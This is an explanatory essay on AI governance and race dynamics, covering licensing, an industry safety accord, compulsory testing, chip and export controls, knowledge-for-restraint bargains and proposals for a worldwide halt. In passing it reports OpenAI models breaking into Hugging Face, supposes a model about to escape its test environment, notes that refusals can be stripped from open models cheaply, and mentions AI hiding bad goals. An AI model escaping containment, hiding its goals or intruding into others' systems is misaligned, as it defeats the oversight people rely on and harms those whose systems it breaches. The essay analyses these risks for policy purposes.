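Suppose, with invented figures, that releasing a model would earn a developer $20 billion and a catastrophe would cost it everything it owns, worth $200 billion. The developer will release the model if the risk of catastrophe is below 10%. If the world would gain $100 billion from the model and lose $100 trillion in a catastrophe, the release is worthwhile for the world only if the risk is at most 0.1%. A safety method that cut the risk from 20% to 5% would then do harm, because the developer would release a model it would otherwise have withheld.

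Guest and his co-authors recommend licences, so that a regulator could block releases that pose more risk than society will accept. They also want governments to restrict access to very large computing clusters, and to deny licences and computing power to developers who are likely to be malicious. They think it is even more important to keep such people from getting the weights of powerful models others have built, and they suggest considering limits on publication.

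They also warn that alignment work can create a false sense of security. A famous shared solution might do this on a large scale if governments took its discovery as proof that the danger had passed and dropped the measures that could reach those who did not adopt it.

### Who would hold back if others did

In a 2026 essay, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, discusses capability restraint, his term for slowing or steering AI development when safety requires it. A company that wants to stay in front can slow down alone only for as long as its lead lasts. If it drops out of the race, the remaining developers are as dangerous as before. He therefore thinks much of the value lies in restraint that covers several developers.

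Carlsmith thinks the AI race may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each side would rather cooperate if it expects the other to. People often describe it instead as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In Carlsmith's example, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes.

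Suppose your country values a world it leads at 1, a world the rival leads at *w*, and extinction at 0. If the rival rushes, your country does better by rushing too, which is worth 0.5, than by holding back, which is worth 0.4*w*. If the rival holds back, rushing is still worth 0.5. Assuming the shared outcome is valued halfway between the two worlds, holding back is then worth 0.9 × (1 + *w*)/2, which is better than rushing whenever *w* is above 0.11. Even bitter rivals could therefore keep an agreement they both trusted.

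The result changes if one side doesn't believe in the danger. A country that thinks rushing carries a 5% risk of extinction and holding back carries none will hold back only if *w* is above 0.9. One that sees no risk will rush unless it doesn't care who leads. Carlsmith acknowledges this problem and credits Karnofsky with emphasising it. A country that doesn't believe in the danger would not want an agreement under which everyone slows down, so promises from its rivals won't change its decision. Others would have to change its mind, penalise racing or limit what it can build.

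The main proposals differ in whom they could reach:

| Instrument | Whom it reaches | What someone must verify | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge | Companies that sign | Whether they keep their word | Everyone else |
| Compulsory testing | Developers who release models in a country that requires it | What a model does, including after fine-tuning | Secret projects and earlier releases |
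| Chip controls | Developers who depend on imported chips | Where the chips end up | Smuggled or home-made chips |
| Action against distillation | Developers who train on closed models' outputs | Who is behind an account | Models trained without copying |
| Rules for hosts and cloud companies | People who rely on somebody else's servers | What customers store and run | Private copies on private machines |
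| Knowledge in return for restraint | Governments that are behind | Whether they are racing in secret | Developers their governments don't control |
| International halt | States that join or yield to pressure | Chips, data centres and research | Hidden chips and new algorithms |

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers. First, companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment and make sure the models don't hack into systems. Second, an internal team should check that these controls work. Third, an independent outside auditor should check them too. Fourth, an independent board committee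 should oversee the arrangement and see that the company fixes any problems.

The accord has no legal requirements or penalties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord covers none of the Chinese companies that publish the strongest open models. Companies also can't monitor copies of a model that other people run.

Gan applied his model of competing labs to the accord and found that it would not slow their race. In the model, three labs each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any of them destroys what all three stand to gain, and one of them wins a commercial prize that is likelier to go to whoever arrives early. A lab accepts another month of delay only if that month reduces the cumulative hazard by at least

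N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of labs | 3 |
| r | Monthly discount for receiving the gains later | 0.25% |
| κ | How strongly a month's head start improves the odds of the prize | 0.075 |
| π | The prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain | 0.5 |

The first term is 0.75% and the second is 7.5%, so a racing lab would want the hazard to fall by about 8.3 percentage points for each month it gives up. Under a rule that slows all three labs equally, no lab loses its place in the race, and together they would accept a month's delay for a reduction of 0.25 points.

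Gan then compares several arrangements over a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field:

| Arrangement | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Three labs race | 75% |
| One lab slows to the jointly best pace and the others respond | 57% |
| All spend 25% of their computing on safety instead of 5%, with no limit on speed | 54% |
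| A common rule sets the pace for all three | 6% |
| A common rule and 25% on safety | 4% |

In the basic case, racing labs spend half their computing on capability research. When everyone has to spend more on safety, moving quickly becomes less dangerous, so that share rises to three quarters. This is another form of the dangerous valley, but here the extra safety work still helps on balance.

The percentages describe a scenario, not a forecast. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and chose κ so that the labs would race at the speed he had assumed. If the starting risk is 25%, a common rule reduces it to 3.8%, still a large improvement. However, the model has no foreign labs and cannot measure how well the accord's audits would work. An auditor who found that a model was about to escape its test environment could prevent a disaster without slowing anyone down.

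Companies would also need to check that a common rule is legal, because agreeing on how fast to develop a product may break competition law. Gan notes that even the accord's regular meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns.

### Compulsory testing

In a July 2026 post, Amodei denied wanting a ban on open models and set out three measures that he and Anthropic support. One is compulsory safety testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology and for signs of misalignment. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

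He thinks banning American companies from using Chinese open models would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate American businesses are rarely the ones likely to misuse a model. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* similarly calls banning open models "a terrible idea" but argues that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels.

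The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. A smaller model is exempt from some of the paperwork if its developer publishes the weights, but a model in this class is not. The duties also apply to foreign companies that offer their models in the EU.

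California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model and report critical safety incidents. Under the Act, releasing a model includes letting others copy and modify it, so these duties also cover open-weight models.

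Neither law requires developers to use a particular safety method, so a developer that refuses a shared one could still comply with both. The laws also do little about people who modify published models. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes responsible for it as a new provider only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. *Beyond the Binary* concludes that current governance frameworks are not equipped to handle the risks of open weights.

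Many likely non-adopters are companies that would skip the solution to save money or time. Governments can enforce rules against them because they have offices, customers and bank accounts within reach. The common objection that rules bind careful developers and miss reckless ones is true of criminals and secret military projects.

A law could require developers to use the shared solution itself. In the example with eight adopters and two non-adopters, this would reduce the total risk from 13.3% to 4.9% if both non-adopters are companies that the law can reach. The risk would fall only to 9.2% if one is a secret project, and would stay at 13.3% if both are. The law might also help the adopters, who would no longer have to worry that a domestic competitor could overtake them by cutting corners on safety.

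Verification is harder for open models because a tester has to find out what a model does after someone fine-tunes it, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss. If the shared solution works by giving an AI good goals, the tester also has to tell good goals from well-hidden bad ones.

Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to take part. He thinks limited cooperation against AI-assisted biological weapons is possible because it is in China's interest too. Rivals are most likely to accept a rule against dangers they share, but such a rule would not necessarily cover everything that makes an AI dangerous.

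### Chips and copied outputs

Amodei's other two measures would limit what developers outside American law can build. He wants the United States and its allies to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling. He also wants them to deter industrial-scale distillation, because it lets a developer build a much better model than its own chips would allow.

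His main aim is to prevent authoritarian governments from gaining military superiority through AI. He thinks the most dangerous Chinese model might be one that nobody outside the army and the security services ever sees. Chip controls can delay such a secret project without its cooperation, which neither a pledge nor a testing law can do, but they don't make it safer.

Chip controls also do nothing to restrain a reckless domestic developer. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that these measures would weaken, which is a reason to check Amodei's argument carefully but not to dismiss it.

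Opponents doubt that export controls work. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) urges governments to abandon those that miss their aims and impose serious costs, and to keep a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools spread widely. ICLE's *You Can't Export Control the Future* argues that the debate overrates chips in the long term. In its view, the places where people use AI matter more, including cloud services, programming interfaces and identity checks.

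Open models, mostly Chinese, trail by four to seven months, so chip controls have not kept China far behind. This lag doesn't settle the dispute, because nobody knows how long it would be without the controls. The controls are also more useful against developers at the frontier than against people who alter published models, since altering a model takes little computing power.

### Weights that anyone can download

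Governments have much more power over closed models than over open ones. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two new models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The company couldn't verify every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

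The order came in a private letter, apparently prompted by concern about a jailbreak, according to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reported later in July that Fable had returned on July 1 with additional safeguards, while Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions.

No letter could have withdrawn Kimi K3 after its weights were public. American export law had also deliberately exempted open models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that a January 2025 rule controlled the export of some closed models' weights but excluded published ones. Former official Chris McGuire said on ChinaTalk that the Trump administration was not enforcing the earlier controls on models.

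Khawam argues that export controls can still work after a model is published if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. These could include the websites that host models and the cloud companies that rent out computers. A host can remove an altered model or refuse to list it, which makes the model harder for casual users to find but doesn't affect existing copies.

Cloud companies could check who their customers are and refuse to run certain models. This would matter most for very large models that few people can run at home. Models small enough for a home computer may trail the best open ones by another five to eight months, so these checks might keep a dangerous ability from individuals for about that long. They would not stop a government or criminal group with its own servers, and they would require cloud companies to know a good deal about what their customers were doing.

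A government could act earlier by requiring a licence to publish dangerous weights. In the United States, this raises the constitutional question of whether weights count as speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the answer unclear and recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections anyway.

Critics also say that such controls would do too much harm. One analysis in Just Security objects that developers would have to vet everyone who wanted a copy, which would destroy open access while doing little about domestic misuse. Another article there warns that if the United States shut down its open models, the world would build on Chinese ones instead. Most governments, universities and start-ups can't afford to train a frontier model, and many can't afford to depend entirely on expensive closed ones.

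This substitution is already happening. National Law Review reports that in mid-2026 Chinese models handled about 61% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many different models. An American licence requirement would therefore reduce the benefits of open models in the United States without removing the most capable ones from circulation. The objection is much weaker against a narrow rule for models that fail tests for catastrophic abilities, especially if China adopted a similar rule.

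China may restrict its developers for reasons of its own. In July 2026, Trivium China Podcast's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments* discussed reports that officials were talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting the transfer of model weights abroad. China later proposed new export controls. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, interprets these as a signal that Beijing can stop the flow of open models, although it isn't doing so now. Such controls could constrain Chinese developers far more effectively than American law, but they might simply keep dangerous models inside China.

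Gan's model supports an unusual safety argument for openness. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead of the others, and all would slow to the pace a common rule would set. He stresses that real releases fall short of this ideal because they are delayed, labs keep some research private, and foreign rivals can use what the labs publish.

### Knowledge in return for restraint

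Governments might also give non-adopters a reason to stop voluntarily. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries that give up nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear technology, partly through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. The preliminary paper *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) examines whether a similar bargain could prevent an AI race.

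The model describes a race between two states, one of which starts *G* discoveries ahead. In each period, each state decides whether to do research. Research costs 1 and produces a discovery with probability ν, but it has a probability φ of causing an accident in which both states lose λ. Each discovery has a probability θ of being transformative AI, which ends the race. From then on, the winner gains τ in every period and the other state loses κ. Each ordinary discovery is worth α per period. The leader receives all of this if only the leader has the discovery, and the states split it if they both do.

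The bargain requires the laggard to stop its research and the leader to hand over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side cheats, both go back to racing for good. The laggard gets knowledge without paying for research, and the leader is sure of reaching transformative AI first. Accidents also become less frequent, because only one state is experimenting.

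Paying the laggard would not work as well as sharing knowledge with it. Once the leader was far enough ahead, it would have no reason to keep paying, and the laggard would foresee this and refuse the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to threaten to rejoin the race.

The bargain works only under some conditions. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, it is enough for the laggard to be far behind, since it then gains little by racing. If they are worth more and the stakes of winning are high, the gap must be neither too small nor too large. Stafford and Trager illustrate this with the following values:

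| α | ν | θ | λ × φ | τ | κ | Discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1 | 4 | 0.95 |

When the laggard is one discovery behind, it would rather race because it has a good chance of overtaking the leader. When it is three or more behind, the leader no longer fears it enough to share. Both accept sharing only when the gap is two discoveries, and if ordinary discoveries are valuable enough, there is no gap at which both accept.

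This complicates the case for chip controls. A government that used them to push its rival further behind might reduce the danger from that rival for a while, but it might also lose its own reason to offer a deal.

In the model, neither side needs to monitor the other perfectly. The leader can tolerate a little secret research by the laggard, and a large secret programme would require hiring and purchases that are hard to hide. However, the model covers only two states and assumes that each controls the AI research in its territory. A government that could not stop its own companies, or people using downloaded models, could not make reliable commitments to the other state.

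The paper is about technical knowledge in general, which can include ways to operate a technology safely. But once a safety method has been given to everyone, the leader can't offer it in exchange for restraint and would have to offer something else, such as help with using the method or access to older, less dangerous capabilities. Open models make that offer less valuable too, because a laggard can already download much of what the leader knew a few months ago.

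An inventor therefore must choose between publishing the solution and trading it. Publishing is better if most developers would adopt the solution anyway. Trading might achieve more if one determined rival accounts for most of the danger, but that rival's AI would remain unsafe during the negotiations.

### A halt that others can check

Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that tries to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, propose much stronger measures in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). They want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere. Governments would later use it for a "Halt", a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI that would last, possibly for decades, until researchers were justifiably confident that development could resume safely.

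Barnett and Scher compare this plan with three alternatives and rate the danger of each:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting harmful regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch, then a Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| The US races to control AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, much as in 2025 | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries deter each other by threatening sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

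The ratings are the judgments of two people who favour a halt, and the low figures in the top row apply only if the halt works. Barnett and Scher admit that a halt would be difficult to carry out, would delay the benefits of AI and is not a complete strategy. But the case for the Off Switch doesn't depend on their pessimism, because someone who thinks a halt is unnecessary today could still want governments to be able to impose one.

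A halt could in principle reach every kind of non-adopter, including those who think the danger is imaginary. Verification would begin with chips, because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones and frontier training needs large data centres that use a lot of power. Inspectors could count chips and monitor how developers use them. Carlsmith suggests that states might build approved data centres in places that are vulnerable to attack, to make the agreement easier for everyone to trust.

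Algorithms are much harder to control. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14. If the leaders stop and a rogue project continues with a fraction *f* of their computing power, it catches up after log₂(1/*f*) halvings:

| Rogue project's computing power | Halving every 5 months | Every 8 months | Every 14 months |
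|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the leaders' | 17 months | 27 months | 47 months |
| 1% of the leaders' | 33 months | 53 months | 93 months |

Progress would probably slow during a halt because fewer people could run large experiments, but AI systems that do research could speed it up again. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition could prevent dangerous development for at least a few years, and perhaps somewhat longer, but he doubts it could do so for decades. If Barnett and Scher are right that the necessary research might take decades, the halt could end before that research is finished.

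A shared solution would make a short halt much more useful, because the halt would only need to give developers time to adopt an existing solution, not give researchers time to discover one. Governments could let projects that use the solution continue and stop only the others. Carlsmith favours a regime of roughly this form, in which developers must show at each new stage that going further is safe.

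Within one country, a regulator can examine a company's evidence without passing its secrets to competitors, but an international inspectorate would employ people from rival states. If developers had to reveal how their models work to prove them safe, American and Chinese officials would each expect the details to reach the other country's laboratories. Any leaked methods would also help illicit projects catch up sooner. Carlsmith hopes that AI-assisted verification or more neutral evaluators might help, but he considers the risk of leaks a serious obstacle to cooperation between rivals.

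### The dangers of enforcement

Carlsmith's largest worry is that restraint could concentrate power. He is not very worried about ordinary domestic regulation, since an aviation authority, for example, can certify planes without building any. No neutral authority exists internationally, so the enforcer might be a single merged AI project or one country with overwhelming military power. Searching the world for secret research on algorithms would require surveillance that he calls "extremely scary in itself".

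The formula gives a rough limit on how risky enforcement could be and still be worthwhile. Enforcement that turned both non-adopters into adopters would cut the total risk from 13.3% to 4.9%, so it would be worthwhile only if it had less than about a 9% chance of causing an equally bad catastrophe, such as a great-power war or a permanent tyranny. If it converted only one of the two, the limit would be about 4.5%. The limit would be much lower for anyone who starts with a much lower estimate of AI risk.

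Restraint might also let authoritarian countries catch up with democratic ones if democracies regulated their own developers while others carried on, or if inspections leaked the democracies' secrets. Carlsmith thinks safety advocates have been too reluctant to admit this trade-off. But an unrestrained race could leave one company or government with extreme power, so declining to enforce anything would not be safe either.

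Delay also leaves people exposed for longer to diseases that safe superintelligence might cure and to other dangers, such as nuclear war, that it might reduce. Carlsmith estimates an individual's risk of death at about 0.75% a year and the risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at about 0.1% a year. On those figures, each further year of delay has to reduce the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point to be worthwhile. He expects the early years of a slowdown to reduce it by well over that amount, but not necessarily the later ones.

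He disagrees with advocates who would stop technical safety work and campaign only for a ban. A halt will probably be imperfect and temporary, and researchers would still need a way to make AI safe by the time the halt ended.

### Preparing to slow down

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support international work on technical and political ways to control how fast automated AI research advances. The letter does not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes it as a request for help in building the means to slow AI development if this ever becomes necessary.

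The letter had 1,324 signatures by early August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) reports that both companies endorsed the letter. It also quotes a count from the day of publication, when about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff had signed.

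The signatories point to the same competitive pressure as in the race models, and add that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. They wrote a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the attack led OpenAI to pause its model training. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said developers might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt.

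Some signatories disagree about where to begin. Dean Ball of OpenAI thinks an agreement between the United States and China would be enough at first. His colleague Jason Wolfe would start with more openness at home about how companies train and use frontier models, because the public can't make democratic decisions without that information.

Nate Soares of MIRI criticised the letter for understating the danger. He compared AI to a bridge that many engineers thought might kill everyone who used it, and said people would close such a bridge immediately. He also doubts that security measures and oversight could contain a self-improving superintelligence. Thezvi agrees that the wording is soft but thinks a blunter letter would have attracted fewer signatures.

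In New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the legislators who sponsored three American state laws on frontier AI also called the recent incidents a warning shot. State laws cannot bind a laboratory in another country, however, and "Pacing the Frontier" asks for tools that could. Verification methods take time to develop and test. Governments would need them before a dangerous non-adopter appeared, because a chip register or an inspection agreement can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.
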